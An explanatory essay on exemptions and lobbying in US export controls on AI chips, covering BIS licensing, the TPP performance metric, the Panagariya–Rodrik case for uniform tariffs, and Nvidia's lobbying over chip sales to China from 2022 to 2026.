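# Exemptions and lobbying in AI export controls and compute rules

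## What exemptions are and why companies and governments ask for them

Export controls are government limits on what people may sell or send abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments have also written rules on renting computing power and on developing the largest models. Nearly all of these rules contain exemptions. An exemption is any provision or decision that frees a product, buyer, country, use or period from a rule that would otherwise apply. Some exemptions are in the rule from the start, while others are granted later, after companies or foreign governments have pressed for them.

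A rule against military supercomputers might also stop the sale of video-game cards if it had no exemptions. But exemptions give every affected company something to ask for, and officials have to judge the requests. One economic argument for uniform rules, which treat all products, buyers or sectors in their scope alike and allow no individual exemptions, is therefore that they attract less lobbying. Testing that argument against real cases requires knowing how exemptions come about, which for AI chips means understanding the US licensing system.

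### From the control list to the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers export controls on civilian goods with military uses. A chip exporter works through the BIS regulations in order.

Exporters first have to classify their product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a Commerce Control List, in which each entry describes a type of product and has a short code. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. A product that matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and usually ships freely. Exporters who are unsure of a product's classification can ask BIS, which commits to answering within 14 days.

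The exporter then checks whether the entry requires a licence, or government permission to export, for the product's destination. Under the version of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), exporters of a middle band of chips needed a licence for three groups of countries, except any close partners among them. Exporters of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that makers stack next to AI processors, needed one only for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Other requirements depend on who will use the product and how. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) covers end users and end uses such as military intelligence and supercomputers, so even an EAR99 product can need a licence.

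A licence exception is a published provision that lets an export go ahead without a licence if stated conditions are met. By using the exception, the exporter certifies to the Bureau of Industry and Security that the conditions hold, and enters a three-letter symbol in the shipping record. Each entry on the control list shows which exceptions are available. For example, the 2025 version of entry 3A090 ruled out the exception for low-value shipments but kept one for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which in practice means top-end gaming cards.

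Where no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications with the Defense, State and Energy Departments under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. The policy affects how many firms apply, because a firm that expects a refusal seldom does. In January 2026 BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected 100 more applications a year because fewer firms would expect a refusal. It estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours a year in total, which covers the forms but not the effort firms spend persuading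 officials.

The steps described so far rest on published text that applies to all exporters, but BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter telling one named company that a particular export now needs a licence, even if no list entry covers the product. This power comes from paragraphs in several of BIS's end-use rules, whose wording the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made consistent. BIS also sends milder notices, such as "red flag" letters that alert a supplier to a suspicious customer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) compares the types of letter.

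According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), chip companies received is-informed letters in 2022, shortly before BIS published its October rule on chip exports to China. The lawyer in that report complained of unequal treatment. A firm with a letter loses sales that a rival without one may still make. But the government can also grant exemptions to a single company this way. When it restricted Nvidia's exports in 2022, it let the company go on developing its new H100 chip in China, export parts to support US customers until 1 March 2023, and fill orders from its Hong Kong facility for a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

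### Measuring chips and models

BIS decides which chips fall under 3A090 mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and such operations make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is the "teraFLOPS" or "TOPS" figure on a datasheet. The last term, *b*, is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by *b* makes the rates comparable. If the results still differ between number formats, the highest counts.

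For example, NVIDIA lists the main version of its H100, released in 2022, at 1,979 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. That rate assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but BIS counts only the dense rate, without the shortcut. Sparsity doubles the figure (NVIDIA, 2022), so the dense rate is half of 1,979, or 989.5. Multiplying this by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figures give the same result (half of 3,958, times 8).

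The main threshold in 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. The entry also covers less powerful chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density reaches 5.92. BIS calculates performance density by dividing TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100's chip has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

TPP describes what a chip can do each second, while a compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, above which a law's duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the Act presumes general-purpose models above that line pose systemic risk and gives their developers further duties, such as incident reporting. Ten thousand H100s running at their theoretical peak would perform that many operations in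 about twelve days, though real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used compute thresholds to decide who had to report to the government, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures in both cases.

### What an exemption can turn on

Exemptions differ in the fact that triggers them, and the same rule may contain several sorts.

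- Product. BIS leaves out of entry 3A090 any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres.
- Destination. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, the agency created a licence exception for countries that had put equivalent controls on the same semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items.
- Recipient. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports, according to the National Law Review (2026).
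- End use or sector. The same November rule spares computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that picks which products or videos to show someone. An exemption of this kind, for one industry or one kind of use, is a sectoral exemption.
- Date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year, to 9 November 2026, a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.
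- Non-enforcement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from that January, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

These kinds of exemption differ in who can benefit. Any maker of a qualifying chip can use a product exemption, and a maker whose chip does not qualify can sometimes change the chip. The 2022 rule on China covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, near copies of its best products with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection-speed test in 2023, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Exemptions by recipient can be much narrower. For example, BIS approves a validated end user in advance, and that buyer may then receive controlled goods without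 a licence for each shipment. Non-enforcement is the loosest kind, since it has no conditions that anyone could check and officials can end it as easily as they began it.

### Reasons for asking

Some requests arise from a real defect in the rule, such as a threshold that catches products nobody meant to restrict. CSET's *A Growing Yard* gives an example from the chip controls. BIS's list of the types of chip it had in mind includes graphics processors but not general-purpose processors (CPUs). As written, though, the rule also requires a licence for a CPU that passes the performance thresholds. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years. A maker of ordinary server processors who asks for relief is asking officials to make the rule match its purpose.

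The foreign availability argument, that a control is pointless because buyers can get a comparable product from a country that does not restrict it, is harder to judge. For AI chips, the short-run evidence is against it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. It forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer, would not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. On those estimates, American sales add to China's computing power and replace very few Chinese chips.

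Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, cite similar figures for Huawei's capacity, about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and shrinking, but they doubt that any gap will last. They argue that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, citing Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which did not keep the machines from American and continental rivals. So even if buyers have no alternative today, an exporter may be right that the control will help to create one. IFP replies that China will build up its own chip industry whatever the United States sells, and this year's chip counts can't settle that central disagreement.

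Allies that already enforce equivalent controls seek exemptions because requiring a US licence for shipments to them adds delay and little security. Exempting these countries also gives other governments a reason to adopt such controls. Exemptions can also protect essential services and supply chains, which a sudden ban can disrupt. The Bureau of Industry and Security included a Temporary General License in its October 2022 chip rule to limit such disruption.

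The commercial reasons are simpler. Nvidia warned in 2022 that the new licence requirement could cost it $400 million in sales. Chipmakers have been among the sharpest critics of the controls, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and often stress that they also depend on China for supplies. China has retaliated with controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

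A firm may also want an exemption because its rivals will not get it. The full title of Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's New AI Accelerator Export Rules* predicts that smaller manufacturers will suffer while Nvidia and AMD "reap the rewards". That could happen under the January 2026 policy, which lets an exporter send China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. A company that sells a million at home can export up to 500,000, while a newcomer that sells 2,000 can export up to 1,000. Such a condition benefits leading companies most, whether or not that was the intent.

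Governments ask for exemptions for similarly mixed reasons. They want chips for their own data centres and orders for their own companies, and they can offer something in return. The one-year suspension of the affiliates rule was part of a trade truce between the United States and China in the autumn of 2025, in which China suspended controls of its own. Governments that grant exemptions have commercial motives too. When BIS loosened its policy on the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

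Officials usually see the defensible and commercial reasons for a request together, and the applicant knows more than they do about supply, customers and rival products. Under the January 2026 policy, for instance, the exporter must certify, with supporting data, that sales to China will not delay any American order, and BIS can check this but starts from the exporter's account.

### Who organises, and what disclosures record

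Most people whom a bad exemption would harm never take part in the argument over it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an exemption is worth $400 million to one chip company and does $1 billion of harm to 340 million Americans by slightly raising a security risk. Each citizen loses about $3, too little to justify spending an afternoon opposing the exemption, while the company would still profit if it spent tens of millions of dollars campaigning for it. Each citizen also has a reason to leave the work to others, because everyone would benefit if the exemption were defeated, including those who did nothing.

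Both difficulties are smaller in a small group. Members notice who is not contributing, and one member may gain so much that it is worth bearing the whole cost alone. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something outsiders do not get, such as a trade union's insurance. The market for advanced AI chips is close to his extreme case of a small group. The January 2026 policy names two eligible products as examples, one from Nvidia and one from AMD. Even with two firms, each has less reason to lobby if relief won by one goes to both. The case for uniform rules rests on this free-rider effect.

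Olson's argument has known limits. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that a few members of a large group may have enough resources and motivation to act for everyone, if acting for a large group takes no more resources than acting for a small one. Something like this happens in export policy, where think tanks argue for strict controls on behalf of the public. So the imbalance we would expect from Olson's argument is a matter of degree, and it would be useful to measure it.

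The obvious source on lobbying is the quarterly reports that lobbying firms, and organisations with lobbyists on staff, file with Congress under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Firms give their income from each client and organisations estimate their total lobbying spending, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. They also list their lobbyists, the subjects and often the bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

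Companies that report their lobbying spending do not have to divide it by subject, name the officials they met or say what they asked for. Nvidia's quarterly totals during the disputes over chip sales to China also include whatever else it lobbied on. A jump in spending while BIS is rewriting a rule suggests a connection, but does not show which exemption the company was seeking.

Much activity also falls outside the Act. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client does not count as that client's lobbyist, so a chief executive's meeting with the president usually does not appear in the reports. Talks with career licensing officers do not count as lobbying contacts, because in the executive branch the Act covers only senior officials and political appointees. Written comments on a proposed rule do not count either, though most are public in the docket.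 Foreign governments' agents generally register with the Justice Department under a different statute, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. An organisation's reported total already includes what it paid to outside firms, so adding the firms' own reports counts that money twice.

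## The argument that uniform rules reduce lobbying

A tariff is a tax on imports that lets domestic producers of the same goods charge more, so they lobby for it. In the 1980s the World Bank pressed developing countries to replace many different tariff rates with rates closer to a single one, as Chile had already done. Economists found this advice hard to justify on efficiency grounds. The standard theory of taxation recommends different rates for different goods, with the highest on goods that people keep buying when the price rises, because taxing those goods changes behaviour least.

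Arvind Panagariya of the World Bank and Dani Rodrik of Harvard asked whether politics could supply a better justification for a uniform tariff. In *Political-Economy Arguments for a Uniform Tariff* (1991), they compared a government that lets each industry lobby for its own tariff with one that has committed to a single rate for all imports but can't resist pressure over how high that rate should be. They built a separate model for each of three reasons why the single rate might end up lower.

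### The free-rider effect

The model for the free-rider effect has *n* industries that compete with imports. The owners of each industry's specialised capital do the lobbying, and workers, who are spread across the whole economy, do not. If an industry employs *l* units of labour as lobbyists, it gets a tariff of *g(l)*. Each extra lobbyist achieves less than the one before. An industry with output *X* then chooses *l* to maximise

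$$g(l)\,X - w\,l$$

where *w* is the wage. It hires lobbyists until the next one would bring in less than they cost.

Panagariya and Rodrik assume that under a uniform tariff the same lobbying effort is spread over all *n* industries, so that *l* lobbyists win a tariff of only *g(l/n)*, which every industry receives. Each lobbyist therefore raises the industry's own tariff by less. In this model only the industry with the most to gain lobbies, because the rate it pays for is already higher than the others would have paid for themselves. Even that industry spends less than it would have on a tariff of its own. As the number of industries grows, the uniform rate falls towards zero, though total spending on lobbying may rise or fall along the way.

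A uniform tariff does not always benefit the country. Some industries would have lobbied little under separate rates and received low tariffs, and the uniform rate may be higher than those. Panagariya and Rodrik show that the uniform rule is better if the industries are numerous or if their potential gains are similar. In their conclusion, they say that the politically active import-competing industries have to be numerous.

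The argument also depends on dividing *l* by *n*. If raising every industry's tariff took no more effort than raising one, the industry with the most to gain would lobby as hard as before, and the others would get its high tariff without lobbying. The country would spend less on lobbying but end up with more protection. So the free-rider effect keeps tariffs down only if officials resist a general increase more than they resist a favour to one industry.

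### The input-price and precommitment effects

The input-price effect can reduce lobbying even when there is only one industry, and so no other industry to free-ride on its efforts. Take a bicycle maker whose bicycles sell for $100 and contain $60 of imported parts, which leaves $40 for wages and profit. A 10 per cent tariff on bicycles alone lets it charge $110 and keep $50. A 10 per cent tariff on everything also raises the cost of the parts to $66, so it keeps $44. The tariff on everything is worth $4 a bicycle to the company instead of $10, so the company will lobby less for it.

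Panagariya and Rodrik assume that no domestic firm makes the parts and that exporters do not use them. Under those assumptions, the uniform tariff leads to less lobbying, a lower tariff and a richer country. If domestic firms do make the parts, the uniform tariff could be better or worse. If exporters use them, a uniform tariff can increase lobbying. A tariff on parts raises exporters' costs, so they pay their workers less, and wages fall across the economy. An industry that lobbies for a higher uniform tariff then gets cheaper labour as well as protection, so it lobbies harder than it would for a tariff of its own.

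A government can fix this by refunding exporters the tariff they paid on their parts, which is called a duty drawback. Panagariya and Rodrik show that a uniform tariff with a drawback does better than separate tariffs. But they point out that the drawback is itself an exception to the uniform rule, and may expose the government to lobbies seeking "further exceptions".

The precommitment effect involves no lobbyists. A government expects its successor to favour one industry, valuing a dollar of that industry's output at more than a dollar. A successor free to choose will give its favourite a tariff and the other industries none. Under a uniform rate, it can protect its favourite only by protecting every industry, which does damage it would rather avoid, so it chooses a lower rate. With two industries that respond equally to prices, the uniform rate is about half what the favourite would have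 got alone. The country may still lose, because the other industry now has a tariff too. Panagariya and Rodrik find that the uniform rule is more likely to help when the favoured industries are a small part of the economy. The commitment works only if the successor cannot repeal the rule.

Panagariya and Rodrik wrote that none of the arguments gives an "unambiguous, airtight case" for uniform tariffs and that governments should decide case by case. Their 1993 journal version repeats this. They also asked anyone relying on the arguments to check that the lobbying exists and that the arguments' conditions hold.

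### From tariffs to chip controls

Panagariya and Rodrik applied their model only to tariffs, not to chip controls. A tariff protects the firms that lobby for it, but an export control reduces chip companies' sales, so they lobby to loosen it. Free-riding weakens lobbying in both cases, which keeps tariffs low but export controls strict. Economists generally consider lower tariffs a gain, but a stricter export control is a gain only if the control is worth having, and the model can't be used to judge that.

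The input-price effect has no close counterpart here, because a chipmaker's costs do not rise much when its rivals may export too, unless they all compete for the same scarce memory. The precommitment effect does apply, because a government that wants to help one national champion would have to loosen the rule for its rivals as well. But this effect is weak if an agency can rewrite the rule by itself, as the Bureau of Industry and Security can. The free-rider effect is easier to judge with a worked example.

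Suppose an export control costs the chip industry $1 billion a year in profit, and that lobbying can win back a fraction *r* of it. Let the cost of winning that much relief for a share *s* of the industry's trade be, in millions of dollars,

$$C = 1{,}000 \times s \times r^2$$

Squaring *r* gives diminishing returns, as in the original model. The *s* reproduces the assumption that relief for ten equal firms takes ten times as much effort as relief for one.

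Suppose a rule makes each of ten equal firms lose $100 million. A firm that lobbies for a private exemption from a fraction *r* of its loss gains 100*r* and pays 100*r*², both in millions of dollars, so it does best at *r* = 0.5. If any relief has to go to all ten firms, the firm still gains 100*r*, but lobbying costs it 1,000*r*², so it does best at *r* = 0.05. The other nine get the same relief without paying, and none of them would gain by lobbying for more.

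In a hypothetical case, one firm has 90 per cent of the trade and loses $900 million. Panagariya and Rodrik count industries without weighing them by size, so making the cost depend on a firm's share of trade changes their model.

| Firm | Relief goes to | Lost profit won back | Firm spends | Firm recovers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal firms | That firm only | 50% | $25m | $50m | $25m |
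| One of ten equal firms | All firms | 5% | $2.5m | $5m | $2.5m |
| Firm with 90% of trade | That firm only | 50% | $225m | $450m | $225m |
| Firm with 90% of trade | All firms | 45% | $202.5m | $405m | $202.5m |

When the firms are equal, the uniform rule cuts the industry's lobbying from $250 million (ten firms at $25 million each) to $2.5 million, and relief falls from half of the lost profit to a twentieth. But the dominant firm cuts its spending by only a tenth, and the control ends up nearly as weak as it would have been with private exemptions. Under this formula, a firm's spending on shared relief equals what it would spend on a private exemption multiplied by its share of the trade.

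Panagariya (1996), in *The Economics and Politics of Uniform Tariffs*, warned of a similar problem. If an economy has a few large import-competing industries and many small ones, the large ones may lobby for a high tariff despite the free-riding, and the small ones then receive it automatically. A uniform tariff could then do more harm than separate rates. He thought this was unlikely in practice. That may be right for a country's industries as a whole, but Nvidia far outsells its competitors in AI chips, so the last two rows of the table are a better guide to its incentives than the first two.

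Equal firms can also cooperate. If the ten firms formed a trade association that could make them all pay, it would weigh the whole $1 billion against the whole cost, aim for *r* = 0.5 and spend $250 million, the same amount the firms would have spent separately. Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily suggests this is a real possibility in any industry with few firms.

The case for a uniform rule is in one way stronger for chips than for tariffs. The industries Panagariya and Rodrik consider make different products, so a tariff for one does not hurt another. Chip companies compete for the same customers, so a firm with the only exemption can take some of its rivals' business. If one of the ten equal firms could capture a fifth of the sales the other nine lose, its exemption would be worth up to $280 million a year instead of $100 million. A uniform rule removes this extra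 gain, which is smaller for the dominant firm because its rivals have few sales to capture.

### How firms can get round a uniform rule

A uniform rule that makes no allowance for harmless sales costs companies more than a rule with exemptions, so they gain more by escaping it. In the example, if a stricter control doubled each of the ten firms' losses to $200 million, a firm that could get a private exemption would spend $100 million on it, four times as much as before. Research on customs bribery, which differs from lobbying but shares the motive of escaping a rule, suggests that stricter rules have a similar effect. Dutt and Traca, whose results VoxEU summarises, studied trade between 128 exporting and 126 importing countries from 1982 to 2000. Corruption usually reduced trade, because officials extorted money from traders. But where tariffs were above roughly 25 to 30 per cent, corruption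 could increase trade, because companies paid bribes to avoid the tariff.

Treating unlike cases alike also produces justified complaints, as when the chip rule requires a licence for a powerful ordinary server processor. A company with a good complaint has customers who will back it up and evidence to show officials, so an official who refuses looks unreasonable. Once the official agrees, companies with weaker complaints will describe their products in the same terms. Advocates of uniform tariffs have had this difficulty too. Panagariya remarked that most of them are too ready to allow their own favourite exceptions, such as the refund to exporters.

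The most serious objection, I think, concerns an assumption in the model.

In Panagariya and Rodrik's model, the government chooses its regime once and keeps to it, so companies can lobby only over the level of the tariff. Real companies can also lobby over where the rule applies. Raising the limit on total processing performance from 4,800 to 5,000, for example, would help only companies with a chip in between, even though the threshold formally treats all chips alike. If there is just one such company, the change is worth as much to it as a private exemption, and no rival can free-ride on its efforts. Companies can also lobby over enforcement, because officials investigate and penalise them one at a time. Repeal benefits every company, so free-riding should discourage lobbying for it, unless one company is large enough to pay for the campaign alone.

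Some evidence from trade policy suggests that closing one route to special treatment makes the remaining routes more valuable. *The Politics of Trade Protection* (2019) examines Morocco, which cut its tariffs across the board under an agreement with the European Union. Non-tariff measures, meaning restrictions on imports other than tariffs, then increased. Sequeira studied tariff cuts in southern Africa and found that customs officials afterwards took higher bribes on goods that still carried high tariffs and found other grounds for demanding payment. Neither case tests uniform rules as such.

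### Chile

Chile is the best-known case of a uniform tariff. According to Edwards and Lederman's *The Political Economy of Unilateral Trade Liberalization* (1998), Chile abolished its import quotas and cut its tariffs from an average of more than 100 per cent to a uniform 10 per cent between 1975 and 1979. The government raised the rate to 35 per cent during a severe economic crisis in 1983 and 1984, then lowered it to 11 per cent by 1991. So the uniform rule did not prevent a large, though temporary, increase under pressure.

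In *On the Design of Tariff Policy*, a World Bank guide that favours uniform tariffs, Tarr (2000) reports that in 1998 the Chilean legislature considered cutting the uniform rate by one percentage point a year, from 11 per cent to 6 per cent by 2003. Industry groups, including the manufacturers' federation SOFOFA, testified in favour, and the cut passed. Tarr concludes that the uniform tariff had persuaded industrialists that a reduction was in their interest. His explanation, which is close to the input-price effect, is that a company that won a higher uniform rate would pay more for its imported materials, and would earn less on its exports because the tariff pushes up the exchange rate.

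The manufacturers' request for less protection is striking, but one country's experience can't show that uniformity was the reason. By 1998 Chilean companies had lived with low tariffs for most of two decades, and those that could not survive without protection had had time to close. The military government that introduced the rule also faced less open opposition than an elected one would have. Even so, Edwards and Lederman conclude that the authorities relied heavily on building coalitions and compensating losers to keep up support for the reforms. The uniform rate therefore did not end political bargaining, some of which was over compensation instead. The rule was also incomplete, because Chile kept a separate system of price bands for a few farm products, which raised the duty on wheat, for example, when world prices fell.

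### Comparisons across countries

In *Corruption and trade tariffs, or a case for uniform tariffs* (1999), Roberta Gatti, an economist at the World Bank, studied a different benefit of uniformity. When categories of goods carry different tariff rates, a customs officer can threaten to put a shipment in a high-rate category unless the importer pays a bribe, or offer a low-rate category in return for one. With a single rate, the category does not affect the duty, so the officer cannot use it to obtain a bribe. Gatti argues that where corruption is widespread, a uniform tariff can therefore raise more revenue and do less economic damage than the rates that tax theory recommends.

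To test this, she compared countries by the standard deviation of their tariffs, a measure of how widely the rates vary, and found that countries with more varied tariffs were more corrupt. In a survey of such research in *Consequences and Causes of Corruption*, Lambsdorff notes that her sample of 34 countries was small and that the causation could run the other way, because corrupt officials may create varied tariffs to have something to charge for. Mueller and Riker describe a study of 88 countries from 1982 to 1997 in which Bandyopadhyay and Roy found evidence that corruption led to more protection.

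Gatti tried to deal with this problem by using instruments, which are quantities that affect tariffs but should have no other connection with corruption. Her instruments were shocks to the prices of a country's exports and imports, and its level of income inequality. Inequality is a doubtful choice because Lambsdorff's survey lists it among the variables that may be both causes and results of corruption. An instrument with its own link to corruption cannot separate the effect of tariffs on corruption from the effect of corruption on tariffs.

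The effect of varied tariffs is also hard to separate from the effect of high tariffs, since a country with very low tariffs has little room for variation. Dutt (2009), in *Trade protection and bureaucratic corruption*, found significantly more corruption in countries with protectionist trade policies, so some of what Gatti measured may be the effect of high tariffs. Gatti (2004), in *Explaining corruption*, later found that trade barriers are linked to corruption mainly through collusion between individuals and customs officials, which fits her original account. But she found no clear link between corruption and capital controls, so the result may not extend to every kind of government restriction.

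The mechanism is the part of this research that is useful for export controls. An official who classifies a chip or judges a licence application has discretion that is worth money to the applicant, who may respond with a bribe or, far more commonly in the United States, by hiring lawyers and lobbyists. None of these studies measured lobbying, though, so they support the free-rider effect only indirectly.

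### Economists who doubt the case for one rate

Economists also disagree about how much uniformity costs. Tarr reports Martinez de Prera's simulations of 13 countries, all of which gained by moving from their actual tariffs to a uniform rate that raised the same revenue. They gained because the damage from a tariff grows with the square of the rate. A 20 per cent tariff on half of all imports and none on the rest does about twice the damage of a 10 per cent tariff on everything. The simulations compare uniform tariffs only with governments' actual tariffs, which lobbying had already shaped, so they do not show that a single rate is the best possible.

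Most academic economists think a uniform tariff is not the best policy. Besides the argument from taxation theory, they object that a uniform rate protects industries unequally if some of them rely on inputs that bear no tariff, such as goods the country exports or services that cannot be traded internationally. They also object that smugglers can evade the tariff more easily on watches than on cars. Tarr replies that nobody has the information to do better. Setting ideal rates for 1,000 categories of goods would require more than 500,000 estimates of how demand for each responds to prices, and he knows of no country that has tried.

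Panagariya takes a middle position. He thinks a uniform rule makes sense where lobbying, or a future government's favouritism, is the main problem. Elsewhere he sees little point in insisting on one, and he guesses that two to four tariff rates would capture most of the available gains while staying simple to administer. Tarr disagrees, arguing that a system with three to five rates has nearly all the faults of a complicated one, because industries will lobby to be moved into a higher band and importers will misdescribe their goods to get into a lower one. He thinks the incentive to lobby becomes small only if the rates are low and close together.

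## US limits on AI chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule set the same technical limits for every chipmaker selling to China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to sell Chinese companies anything above them. By the summer of 2025, the government was deciding chip by chip what Nvidia and AMD could sell there and asking for part of the revenue. The same few companies have lobbied under both arrangements, so the chip controls are a useful, if messy, test of the free-rider argument.

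### Chips built to fit under the limits

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both a total processing performance of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by cutting the connection speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower connection slows training somewhat, but each chip could still do as many AI calculations as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

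In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density and added a lower band. A chip now also needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia announced three more chips for China the next month. The main one, the H20, was an H100 with fewer working cores. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at up to 6.69 times the H20's speed. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by that figure gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,370, and a density of about 2.9 if the two chips are the same size. By these estimates, the H20 was just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 TPP limit and about a tenth below the 3.2 density limit.

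The H20 was weak on the quantity BIS measured, but it kept fast memory, which the thresholds left out. Fast memory matters more for running a trained model than for training one.

None of this required an official's agreement. Every chipmaker can design around the same published threshold, and in these years Nvidia put its effort into that engineering. Panagariya and Rodrik's tariff model leaves out this drawback of uniform thresholds, since an industry cannot redesign itself to escape a tariff on imports.

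### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was still under the thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself about three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

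The Congressional Research Service points to two legal problems with that arrangement. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and the statute behind the controls forbids BIS to charge for considering or issuing a licence. The 15 per cent share also creates a conflict of interest, because it gives the government a financial stake in sales whose safety it is supposed to judge.

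Foreign governments were bargaining over the controls at the same time. In the spring BIS had told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Every software company got the relief without having to pay for it. China had won it by controlling exports the United States needed, a kind of pressure that the free-rider effect does little to explain.

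John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected to the H20 decision and proposed replacing fixed thresholds with a limit that would stay just ahead of the best chip China could make in quantity. This would build foreign availability into the rule, so no company would have to argue it separately. Someone would still have to estimate what Chinese factories can produce, and I expect exporters would lobby over that estimate instead.

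### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists grew from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade body for American chip companies, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and its filings show the Commerce Department as its top priority.

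Lobbying seems to have grown more because stricter rules raised the value of escaping them than because the government abandoned a uniform rule. CBS News dates the increase to December 2024, when the Biden administration tightened the controls, some months before any company won a special arrangement. Nvidia had also become a much larger company, and it had a new administration to persuade.

The sums are strikingly small. In the previous section's worked example, a firm seeking a private exemption spends half of what it recovers. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending in 2025 was about 0.1 per cent of its H20 charge. Either relief was very cheap or the disclosures miss most of the lobbying, and there is good reason to suspect the second. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later decision on the H200 to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive,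 Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with President Trump. People familiar with the calls told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, at times called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler several times a day. Nvidia describes Teter's dealings with officials as respectful.

Nvidia lobbied hard even though AMD got relief for its own chip each time Nvidia did, which is how the dominant firm in the worked example behaves. An unnamed former SIA official told CBS News that Nvidia had come to dominate the association, where Teter has sat on the board since 2018, and had even blocked statements acknowledging the government's security concerns. If that account is right, the association was less a coalition of equals than a second lobbying channel for the member with the most at stake. The claim rests on one person's memory, and SIA did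 not respond to CBS News.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, two large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported a bill that would have restricted Nvidia's sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed that year, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. While chips were scarce, this would have given Microsoft and Amazon priority over buyers in those countries when they bought chips for their data centres.

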